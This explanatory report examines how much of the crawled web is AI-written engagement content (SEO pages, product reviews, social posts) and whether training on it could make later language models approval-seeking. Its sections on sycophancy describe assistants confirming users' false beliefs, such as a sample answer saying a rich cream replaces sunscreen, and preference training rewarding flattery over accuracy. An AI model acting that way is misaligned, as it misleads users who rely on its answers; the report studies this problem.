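# AI-written engagement content in web crawls and its effect on later language models

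## What is the concern about AI-written engagement content?

Engagement content is text published mainly to win clicks, sales, search rank, likes or shares, such as product descriptions, customer reviews, promotional posts and articles built to rank in search engines. Language models have written a growing share of it since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of this text sits on public web pages, which developers copy to train new language models. The concern is that new models will learn a style suited to selling and pleasing from earlier models' output, and will then produce answers that please users when they should inform them.

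### One product page, followed through

Suppose a shop owner sells a moisturiser through Shopify, a platform for online stores with a built-in text generator called Shopify Magic. Merchants can ask the generator for a tone. Shopify's examples include "Persuasive", which is passionate and inspiring, and "Supportive", which is friendly and empathizes with the customer. The owner types in a few facts (50 ml, oat extract, no perfume), asks for a persuasive tone and gets this: "Your skin has been waiting for this. One touch of our silky oat cream and every morning feels like a fresh start. You deserve it!" She publishes it unchanged. This is not unusual. Amazon reports that independent sellers on its site created more than 12 million listings with generative AI in 2025.

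Some weeks later, a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, reaches the page. The snapshot it collects is called a web crawl. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, has the largest open archive of these snapshots. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and extracts the plain text from them. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to block crawlers, and gives priority to sites near the core of the web's link network, so a small shop's site may never be included. If it is included, the copy is permanent, because Common Crawl never alters its raw archive files after writing them. Anyone training a model years later can still use the shop's sales text, even if the shop has closed.

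A developer then takes the crawl, removes pages that look useless or harmful, and trains on the rest. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages, forums, blogs and posts among the company's sources, and spam among the things its filters remove. Whether the moisturiser page counts as spam depends on the filter. If the page passes, its three sentences become part of the text a later model learns from.

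### What a model learns from the page

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. The model assigns a probability to every candidate. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. For example, if the text is "every morning feels like a fresh start" and the model gives "start" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. If the probability is 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. Training lowers the average penalty over billions or trillions of examples. The penalty measures only how well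 the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true or in good taste.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant. It can imitate many kinds of writer because its training text includes many kinds of writer, and a good guess at the next word depends on who is writing. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs roleplay characters*, illustrates this with a half-finished review by someone who has used a moisturiser for six weeks. Finishing it well requires picturing a person with dry skin who reads about skincare and spends too much on it. Finishing a memo about a board meeting requires picturing a different person. According to the essay, Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote both samples, so the enthusiastic customer review is itself AI-written text on a public page. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*,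 call these learned characters personas and compare a base model to an author who must keep track of the people in a story.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows when pages like the moisturiser's could change how a model writes. Suppose 80% of promotional writers' sentences are gushing, compared with 10% of everyone else's. When the opening words of a text give no hint of who wrote it, the model predicts best by weighting the two groups by their share of the training text. If promotional writing makes up 20% of that text, the chance that the next sentence is gushing is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. If that share doubles to 40%, the chance rises to 38%. But if the text opens like a laboratory report, the model can rule out the promotional group, and the chance stays near 10% however many product pages the crawl holds. A base model can therefore learn from a lot of sales copy and still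 use that style only on sales pages.

An assistant's reply to a user differs from a sales page or a laboratory report, and its style depends heavily on post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. A suitable prompt can partly make a base model act like an assistant without these stages. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the unfinished sentence "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", which a next-word predictor completes by answering a question. Post-training makes this behaviour consistent. Developers first continue training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific review, distinguishes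 two main sorts of reward, those based on human preferences and those for answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics or code.

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as selecting and refining one persona, "the Assistant", from material supplied by pretraining. They conjecture that if developers left an assistant's emotional expression alone, the assistant would probably mimic expressions common in the pretraining text, especially those of earlier AI assistants. The moisturiser page might influence later models in this way, but the extent depends on how much of an assistant's manner developers leave alone.

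### Cheerful, persuasive and sycophantic text

Three related terms are easy to confuse. "Engagement content" describes a text's purpose. An "approval-seeking style" is a way of writing meant to please the reader through praise, cheerfulness, reassurance or avoidance of disagreement. "Sycophancy" is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

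Suppose a user asks an assistant about the oat cream and adds, wrongly, that a cream this rich surely makes sunscreen unnecessary. A cheerful answer might read, "Lovely choice! You will still need sunscreen on top, though. Enjoy the beach!" The tone seeks approval, but the advice is correct. A persuasive text might read, "Dry skin cracks. Stock ends Friday. Order today." It pushes the reader to buy without using praise or cheer. A sycophantic answer might read, "Correct. A rich cream provides sufficient protection." Its tone is flat, but it is the only one of the three that confirms the user's false belief.

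A product page cannot be sycophantic in this sense, because it is written for everyone and doesn't respond to anything a reader has said. The closest equivalent on the open web is a reply, such as a comment assuring the author of a social post that they are right. So even a model that learned to write exactly like the moisturiser page would have learned only a style. To become sycophantic, it would have to generalise from pleasing readers with adjectives to pleasing users with agreement. That may happen, because people who do one may often do the other, but it needs separate evidence.

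Researchers have begun to separate style from substance in sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used chatbots that had the same instructions on tone and conversational style and differed only in how they responded to a participant's views. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate chatbot conversations and sorted their impressions into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. Excitement is clearly a matter of style and uncritical agreement a matter of substance, but obsequiousness is harder to classify. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked inside models. They treat sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement as three behaviours, each of which they could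 strengthen or weaken without affecting the others.

Other research uses "sycophancy" more loosely. Some studies count agreement with factual errors, while others count support for a user's politics or conduct in a quarrel. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) criticizes the existing classifications for leaving out the emotional side altogether. A finding about sycophancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. If a model uses more exclamation marks than its predecessor, that alone does not show that it has become more sycophantic.

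### Why the habit would matter

An assistant that aims for approval gives up accuracy whenever the two conflict, which happens often in conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) point out in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that people who want to preserve a bond soften difficult truths, tell white lies and avoid directness. A model that learns from such people could learn to put approval above accuracy as well as to copy their tone. The damage would also be hard to see, because users bring assistants many questions with no agreed answer to check against, such as those about a failing relationship or a moral dilemma.

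Training meant to remove this fault can deepen it. Developers shape an assistant's manner largely by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training the model to produce answers like the preferred one. In the sunscreen example, a rater who shares the user's mistake may prefer an answer that warmly confirms it to one that corrects it. Training then makes the confirming answer more likely. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) explains that a model trained on human feedback learns to optimise for approval, and that an approved answer need not be true or helpful.

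Raters can spot crude flattery, and people in the studies by Rehani and colleagues counted obsequiousness against a chatbot. But they counted excitement in its favour, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people often preferred a sycophantic answer if it was well written. More ratings of the same kind would not obviously help. Rewards that a program can verify avoid the problem in mathematics and code, but no program can check most marriage advice.

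### The five claims

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that roughly a quarter of crawlable pages now contain AI-written text. They infer that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. The concern about engagement content is more specific, because it is about the direction in which the style moves. It holds in full only if all of the following are true.

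1. People publish AI-written engagement content in volume, on pages that crawlers can reach. A high share of AI-written pages overall does not settle this, since a council notice or a software manual can be AI-written too.

2. The text is more approval-seeking than the human text it displaces. Human copywriters were promising silky skin long before 2022. If a model's gushing page merely takes the place of a person's gushing page, the crawl is no sweeter than before.

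3. The text survives filtering. Developers discard much of what crawlers collect, and sales copy is an obvious candidate for removal. On the other hand, models write fluent and grammatical prose, which a filter may take for quality.

4. A model that learns the manner in pretraining still shows it to users after post-training. Here the concern has a strong rival, because researchers usually blame sycophancy on preference training, which would operate whatever the crawl contained.

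5. Repetition over model generations strengthens the habit instead of diluting it. Sellers keep the wording that sells and readers share the posts they like, so each round of text could be a little more pleasing than the last. But every new model also trains on decades of older human writing, and every developer reworks the model's manner afresh.

The full concern requires all five claims to be true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If only the fifth claim is false, later models would inherit a slightly promotional tone, which would be a nuisance but would not grow. If any of the claims is false, that rules out only this route to a flattering assistant. A developer can still produce one from a crawl with no AI-written text if its example answers flatter or its raters like flattery.

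## How much of the crawled web is written by AI?

The best available estimate is that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained AI-written text, meaning text that a language model generated or substantially edited. Other studies give figures from 10% to 50%, mostly because some counted every page in a crawl while others counted only new pages or only new articles. But two studies that ran the same detector on the same archive still differ by a factor of three for English pages, and their methods explain only part of that difference.

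### From flagged pages to a true share

A detector is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Open Pangram, the most important one here, was trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated writing. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, on the theory that AI text is more predictable than human text.

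Every detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. Its sensitivity is the share of AI text it catches, and its specificity is the share of human text it clears. Suppose the true share of AI-written pages is p. The detector then flags p × sensitivity of all pages correctly and another (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. Setting the sum equal to the flagged share and solving for p gives:

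true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, suppose a detector with 99% specificity and 60% sensitivity flags 10% of pages as AI-written. The true share of AI-written pages is (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.59, or about 15%. Statisticians call this adjustment the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The correction can also lower a figure. With the 95.5% specificity and 72% sensitivity that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text, the same 10% becomes 8%. They measured specificity on English pages crawled before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of those pages. They also ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from the same period. It flagged two, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly mistakes.

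Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of AI-written web pages, so the team used benchmark collections of texts whose origin is known. Open Pangram detected from 66% to 100% of the English AI text in them, depending on the collection. The 72% comes from RAID, which mostly holds output from 2023-era models.

Error rates also vary by type of page. Among pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of English .com pages, 2.2% of .edu pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language as AI-written. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates cause them. Applying one correction to the whole web would distort any comparison between kinds of site.

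### Every page in a crawl

Visokay and colleagues handle these errors most thoroughly. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In each snapshot, they sorted sites into six bands by how well other sites link to them, sampled sites from every band, and picked pages at random within each sampled site. This gave them enough pages from rare kinds of site, and they reweighted the results to match the crawl. After removing menus and other boilerplate, they kept only pages with at least 500 characters of text (about 80 English words).

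Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars also scored those containing English. A statistical model then replaced the formula above, allowing error rates to differ by language, page length, domain and link band. The estimated share in August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4% (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability if the model is right). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

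The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Nobody can measure false alarms on 2026 pages directly, because nobody knows which of those pages people wrote. The model is based on the assumption that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after the pre-2022 crawls, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions with this assumption give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gives 27.7% but fits the data much worse. In a small pilot where specificity could drift gradually instead, the final share fell to between 9% and 22%, and AI text appeared to decline late in the series. The pilot data could not distinguish this version from the main one.

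A detector may flag more pages because more of them contain AI text or because it is producing more false positives, and the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell which. A large rise in AI text since 2022 is not in doubt, because other detectors and samples also show it, but the recent acceleration is less certain.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, report a much lower figure. They ran Open Pangram on 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2021 to July 2026. It flagged 10% of the July 2026 pages, a figure not corrected for detection errors. The team works at Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, whose *Methodology* (2026) describes a check against a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3. The two detectors agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but this overstates their agreement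 on flagged pages, because most pages are easy to clear as human-written. If both flagged equally many pages, the published statistics imply that they agreed on only about six in ten of the pages each one flagged. Their totals were still close, which matters more for estimating the share of pages written by AI.

### New pages and new articles

A crawl mixes recent pages with pages that are decades old, so the AI-written share should be higher among new pages than in the crawl as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample. As a rough calculation, if Open Pangram flags 35% of newer pages and 1% of older ones, an overall rate of 10% means that only 26% of the crawl is newer than ChatGPT.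 If the real proportion is higher, undated new pages must contain less AI text than dated ones.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also estimated 35%, but for mid-2025 and with a different method. The researchers sampled pages by the date the Internet Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025, and used the oldest saved copy of each. The sample was roughly 10,000 addresses a month, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The researchers took the longest paragraph from each English page, discarded those under 100 words, and ran the rest through Pangram v3, another commercial detector. They counted both AI-generated and AI-assisted text.

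The study did not correct for detector error. It used Pangram v3 partly because the detector made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words in the study's own tests, which used 20 AI texts and 20 human texts per length band. A detector with a 5% error rate has about a one-in-three chance of classifying all 20 texts correctly, so these tests can rule out a high error rate but not a low one.

The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite sells search marketing, so it has a commercial interest in what publishers believe about AI articles. It reports that a year after ChatGPT's launch, 36% of new English articles were written mainly by language models. The share reached 48% after two years and then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

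Graphite sampled random addresses from Common Crawl and kept 55,400 pages that were in English, had at least 100 words and a publication date, carried "article" markup in their code, and were labeled articles or listicles by the firm's own classifier. Article markup helps search engines identify a page, so sites that seek search traffic are more likely to include it. Finding that half of these articles were written by AI therefore doesn't mean that half of all new pages were.

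Graphite's detection method looks sound. The firm averaged the results of three commercial detectors, which wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. They missed under 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had reworked.

| Study | Pages counted | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with 500+ characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
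| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages among these | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

Graphite's plateau seems to conflict with the acceleration in the crawl as a whole. Some of the conflict disappears when new pages are considered separately from existing ones. If AI's share of new pages holds steady at 50%, its share of all pages keeps rising towards 50% as new pages are added. But that rise should slow as the gap closes, and Visokay and colleagues find it speeding up. Both results could be right if AI's share is still climbing on pages that are not articles, such as product listings, or if site owners are using AI to rewrite old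 pages. Part of the acceleration may instead come from detectors mistaking human writing for AI writing. No study has separated these possibilities.

Graphite suggests that the plateau arose because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search. Its only support is its own research, which found that AI had generated 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. Axios also notes that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl. Writing on those sites is presumably mostly human, so all the Common Crawl figures may overstate AI's share of the web, though they are still the right figures for anyone who trains on the crawl.

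### One detector, two answers

Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026, while Bestvater and colleagues found 10% a month earlier. Both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl. The AI-written share of English pages has recently grown by 10.8 percentage points a year, so the extra month accounts for less than one point of the difference. Weighting shouldn't matter much either, because a simple random sample mirrors the crawl and the stratified sample is reweighted to do the same.

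The minimum page length strongly affects the estimate. Only 58% of the pages in Common Crawl have the 500 characters of main text that Visokay and colleagues require. The rest include login screens, navigation pages and very short texts. If English pages are typical and the detector would flag none of the short ones, 32.8% of pages that meet the minimum is equivalent to 19% of all pages. Pew Research Center mentions no minimum length. It also used Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which keeps menus and footers, so a few AI-written paragraphs can be mixed with a lot of human-written boilerplate. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages under these looser conditions. Pew's 10% is below this range, although their paper says the range brackets it.

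Error correction seems to explain almost none of the remaining difference. Correcting Pew's 10% for missed pages raises it to only about 15%, even if the detector caught as little as 60% of AI text. For the other estimate, the fitted model's error rates imply that Open Pangram caught roughly 93% of AI text on English pages after 2022, far more than the 72% it caught on RAID. At that rate, the missed pages and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the detector must have flagged about a third of the English-only pages before any correction.

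Practically every flag on a page from before 2022 is a mistake, so these pages can help explain why the two studies' estimates differ. Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of their English pages from that period, but their sample contains extra pages from well-linked sites, where false alarms are most common. Reweighting their published rates to the normal mix of sites gives about 3.2%, and including short pages in the total lowers that to about 1.9%. Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 1% in the same period. Visokay and colleagues' setup therefore produces about twice as many flags on old human pages, as it does on 2026 pages (19% against 10%). The gap on the old pages could come from a difference in settings, but not from one sample containing more AI text.

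The most likely reason the two studies differ is the threshold for counting a page as AI-written. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Pew Research Center counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher, a cut-off it chose to match Pangram 3.3. Visokay and colleagues set theirs so that the detector would flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, which may correspond to a different score. The clutter in Pew's text could also have lowered its scores. The two teams may also have defined English differently. Adding pages that mix English with another language would lower the larger study's figure from 33% to about 28%. But Open Pangram flagged so many of those pages from before 2022 that Pew's sample, with an early rate of only 1%, is unlikely to have included many of them.

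Running both setups on the same few thousand pages would settle most of this. Until someone does, the English share is best treated as uncertain by a factor of about two. The higher figure is probably more relevant to training data, since developers also extract the main text and drop very short pages. But a total of 33% would require a lot of new text. If half of new English pages are AI-written, two-thirds of all crawled English pages must have appeared, or been rewritten, after ChatGPT's release.

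### Words and punctuation

Bestvater and colleagues also counted features that AI text is known for, which needs no detector. The counts cover pages published since ChatGPT's release and compare early 2023 with 2026:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| 27 AI-typical words and phrases | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

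The features rose at different times. The AI-typical vocabulary, which includes "delve", "tapestry" and "testament", went from 11.9 to 21.4 between the first and second halves of 2023 and has risen only a little since. Em dashes stayed roughly flat until 2025 and then doubled. The early jump in vocabulary is uncertain because few dated pages in the first crawls of 2023 can have been newer than ChatGPT, so the starting figure comes from a small sample. The word list also includes "key", "essential", "perfectly" and "valuable", which human copywriters have always liked. If later samples contained more commercial pages, the count would rise even if AI writing did not. These counts support the upward trend, but they can't be converted into a share of pages written by AI.

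### The 57% claim

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) studied machine translation in crawls from December 2017 to February 2020, well before ChatGPT. It is the source of the 57% that many articles give as the share of the web generated by AI, but that figure covers only translated sentences. The dataset contained 6.4 billion sentences, all of which had a translation elsewhere in the crawls. Of these, 57.1% existed in three or more languages, and the poor quality of such translations suggested that machines had made most of them. The calculation excluded untranslated sentences, and only 9.4% of English sentences had a translation.

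Vice's *A 'Shocking' Amount of the Web is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine* restated this as over half of the sentences on the web. Later, Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* left out that the figure covered only translated sentences, and Business Insider, relaying Forbes, reported that AI had generated 57% of internet content. The original study did find that the sentences with the most translations often came from engagement content, such as low-effort English articles about deciding to be happy, which were probably published for advertising revenue and then translated in bulk.

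### Where the AI-written pages are

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues rank sites by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top band contained AI-written text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom band. The top band has about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, Yahoo and the Internet Archive. The two lowest bands consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. They hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase in AI-written text since December 2021.

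The differences between domains are larger. The share is 29.5% on .com, 20.4% on .net and 14.6% on .org, but only 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov, partly because .com pages are more often in English. After the team gave every domain the same mix of languages, page lengths and link bands, the share on .com was still 26.4%, compared with 7.0% on .edu and 7.5% on .gov. Bestvater and colleagues also find AI text concentrated on commercial domains, but their estimates are lower, at about 9% on .com in 2026, 4.6% on .org and around 1% on .edu and .gov.

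Pages with no English had an estimated AI share of 17.0%, about half that of English-only pages. This is the least reliable estimate in the study by Visokay and colleagues, because Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI text in their non-English benchmark, which covers few of the web's languages and contains output from 2023-era models. The estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% under reasonable changes to the model, but remains below the English-only share throughout. Pages of 300 words or more had about twice the AI share of pages under 150 words (30.2% against 15.2%). Some of that gap may be an artefact, because detectors perform poorly on short text and the model does not adjust sensitivity for length.

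A commercial domain is only a rough sign of engagement content, and none of these studies sorted pages by purpose. The 24% figure also leaves out much of the text relevant to studying approval. Crawlers cannot reach text behind logins or in apps, many large social platforms block them, and the 500-character minimum removes individual posts, comments and reviews. A page that collects many reviews can pass the minimum, but the detector gives the whole page one score.

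## Who publishes AI-written SEO pages, reviews and social posts, and do crawlers collect them?

The three main kinds of AI-written engagement content are pages built to rank in search engines, product reviews and social posts. Researchers have measured all three, but with different detectors and on different dates. A platform that blocks crawlers may add nothing to a crawl even if it is full of AI text, so the amount published and the amount collected need to be measured separately.

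### Pages built to rank in search

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means writing and arranging web pages so that search engines rank them highly. Site owners can earn money from the visitors this brings. Advertising networks such as Google's AdSense pay them for ads that visitors see or click, affiliate links earn a commission if a visitor goes on to buy something, and a plumber's advice page may bring in a customer. Language models can make it profitable to publish thousands of pages that each earn very little. If an article about storing eggs will earn $3 in its lifetime, a site owner would lose money by paying a freelancer $50 to write it, but could make a profit on it and 20,000 similar articles if a model can write each one for a few cents.

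He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked for sites that consist mostly of AI-written text. They took 15 pages from each site, removed menus and other repeated material, and kept only English pages with at least 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). They scored every page with Binoculars, an AI-text detector, then used a classifier to label each site based on the spread of its scores. Binoculars often misclassifies single pages, but its errors matter less over 15 pages from the same site. On test sites of known origin, the method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of AI-written ones.

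The team applied this method to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl and dated each site by its earliest sampled page. AI text dominated 2.0% of the sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025 and 20.9% of those from January to July 2026. Across all the sampled sites, which go back to 2020, the figure is 7.3%.

The fall after early 2025 may not be real, because Binoculars fails to detect text from newer models. In September 2026 it missed all 67 sites the team had made with Wix's updated AI site builder and every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds. The sample also leans towards larger sites, because a site needed 15 suitable pages to qualify and only 9% of those drawn had them. A small shop with a dozen short product descriptions would have been excluded.

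Much of this publishing is done for money. The researchers found clear signs of a financial motive, such as ads, affiliate links or a service for sale, on 79.6% of the AI-dominated sites and 59.9% of the others. Many of the AI-dominated sites belong to ordinary businesses, including plumbers, heating contractors and behavioural health clinics. These sites carry AdSense more often than other sites (16.9% against 12.1%), but they less often ask readers to subscribe or donate (3.1% against 8.6%). Their owners seem to earn from single visits, so they need pages that rank well and attract clicks, and have little to gain from readers who like a page enough to return.

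Some owners work on a large scale. Eighteen of the sites share one AdSense account. Each covers a narrow subject such as eggs, credits every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait, and has between 8,358 and 26,316 posts. Another 32 sites have no ads or affiliate links. They link to other sites whose owners pay SAPE, a Russian network, for the links because these can raise a site's search ranking.

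AI text also appears on sites older than ChatGPT. Among 34,172 sites with pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14.0% had later pages that scored clearly closer to AI text. When the researchers shuffled the page dates at random, only about 1% did. Other owners have revived dead addresses. HackySackGame.com, for example, showed only a placeholder page in 2013 and later offered injury advice. An old address may keep the links it gained earlier. Those links would help it in search and probably also in Common Crawl, which favours well-linked sites.

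Since 2024, Google's spam policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, with little benefit to users. Google does not ban AI text in itself, and the rule also applies to pages written by people. Google can demote offending sites or remove them from its results. The 18 sites that share one AdSense account appear to clearly violate the policy. Google probably wouldn't penalize a plumber's site for having ten AI-written advice pages.

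It is not clear how well AI-dominated sites rank. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing and examined the top 20 results. For 43.8% of the queries, at least one AI-dominated site made the top ten. AI-dominated sites had a median position of 12, compared with 11 for other sites, and the researchers conclude that Bing barely demotes them. But this comparison covers only sites that reached the top 20. If Bing kept most AI-dominated sites out of its results, those that remained could still rank about as well as other sites.

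The overall share doesn't settle the matter either. AI text dominated 13.6% of the sites in Bing's results, between the 7.3% for all sampled sites in the crawl and the 25.0% for new ones, but nobody knows what mix of old and new sites to expect in Bing's results. Graphite's finding that AI articles do badly in Google is ambiguous for the same reason, since Google may be demoting them or the articles that rank may be older.

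### Product reviews

Sellers were paying for positive reviews long before ChatGPT. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* describes an experiment in which shoppers were repeatedly fooled by products with bought reviews and were suspicious of honest ones. Language models make fake reviews almost free to produce, whether they praise the seller's own product or attack a competitor's. AI-written reviews can also be genuine, as when a satisfied customer asks ChatGPT to turn three notes into a paragraph. A detector cannot distinguish that review from an invented one.

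The measured shares of AI-written reviews are small. In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) ran ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, on 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera equipment and 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants. Between 2022 and the summer of 2023, the flagged share rose from about 3% to 6% on Amazon and from about 1.5% to 2.3% on Yelp. If the early flags were false alarms, the real share by summer 2023 was perhaps 3% on Amazon and 1% on Yelp, or somewhat more if ZeroGPT missed many AI-written reviews.

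Two years later, Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, examined 30,000 reviews of 500 Amazon best-sellers. Spero runs Pangram, which sells the detector used in the study and gains from public worry about AI text, yet the share was only 3%. Of the AI-written reviews, 93% carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge, so many may come from real customers. Amazon removes reviews it considers fake, and neither study could count those.

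The two studies found different patterns in star ratings. In Spero's sample, 74% of AI reviews gave five stars, compared with 59% of human reviews, and only 10% gave one star, compared with 22%. Knight and colleagues found similar ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews, but their comparison includes reviews from before ChatGPT. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, people wrote about 3,700 of the 5,824 flagged Amazon reviews, which would reduce a true 15-point gap in five-star ratings to a measured gap of about 5 points. Their result is therefore weak evidence against a gap. In *Combat AI With AI* (2023), a study from the GPT-3 era, Yelp reviews that the detector attributed to AI also had higher ratings, by 0.43 stars on average.

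There is also evidence that AI adds to negative reviews. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) analysed 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews without using AI detectors. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link the review to a confirmed transaction or experience. Fakes should be more common among unverified reviews, so those should change more when AI improves. The researchers compared the two groups shortly before and after OpenAI released models or cut prices in 2023 and 2024. In the week after these events, unverified reviews shifted towards one star and away from five, relative to verified reviews of the same companies. New models, rather than price cuts, drove the effect.

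Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using the new models to attack rivals. They add that Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and that its filters may catch self-praise more reliably than attacks. Another possible explanation is that the models made it easier for customers with genuine complaints to write them.

A study of Italy's ChatGPT ban gives some support to the innocent explanation. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023, and *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) used the ban as a natural experiment. *AI-written reviews are more extreme*, a Science Says newsletter summary of the later journal version, reports on 117,816 reviews of European hotels. Access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews by 2% and their length by 9%, and it made the wording of one- and two-star reviews harsher. If a model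 helps both happy and unhappy customers write more strongly, a crawl with many AI-written reviews would contain stronger praise and harsher criticism.

US law targets deception, not the use of AI. The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, issued by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has been in force since October 2024. It bans selling or buying fake reviews and paying for positive or negative ones. Its central provision, quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, covers reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what experience the reviewer had. An honest customer who gets help from ChatGPT doesn't break the rule, so Spero overstates the law by calling AI-generated reviews illegal.

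Violations can cost up to $53,088 each, according to another law firm, Benesch, but enforcement has been slow. The FTC sent its first ten warning letters in December 2025. On the same day, it cleared an AI company of responsibility for fake reviews, although the company had earlier settled with the agency (DLA Piper, 2025). Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a May 2026 federal complaint against a business called Premium Home Service. This enforcement has probably removed few AI-written reviews from the web.

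### Social posts

People post on professional networks to win clients, jobs and followers. For years, LinkedIn encouraged them to use AI by building a writing assistant into its post button, though it has since removed the assistant. A newer motive is to influence AI tools. EMARKETER's *LinkedIn’s AI content boom makes original brand expertise more valuable than ever* quotes figures that rank LinkedIn second only to Reddit among the sites AI search tools cite, and it suggests that some brands post there for this reason. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that companies promote products on Reddit for the same reason.

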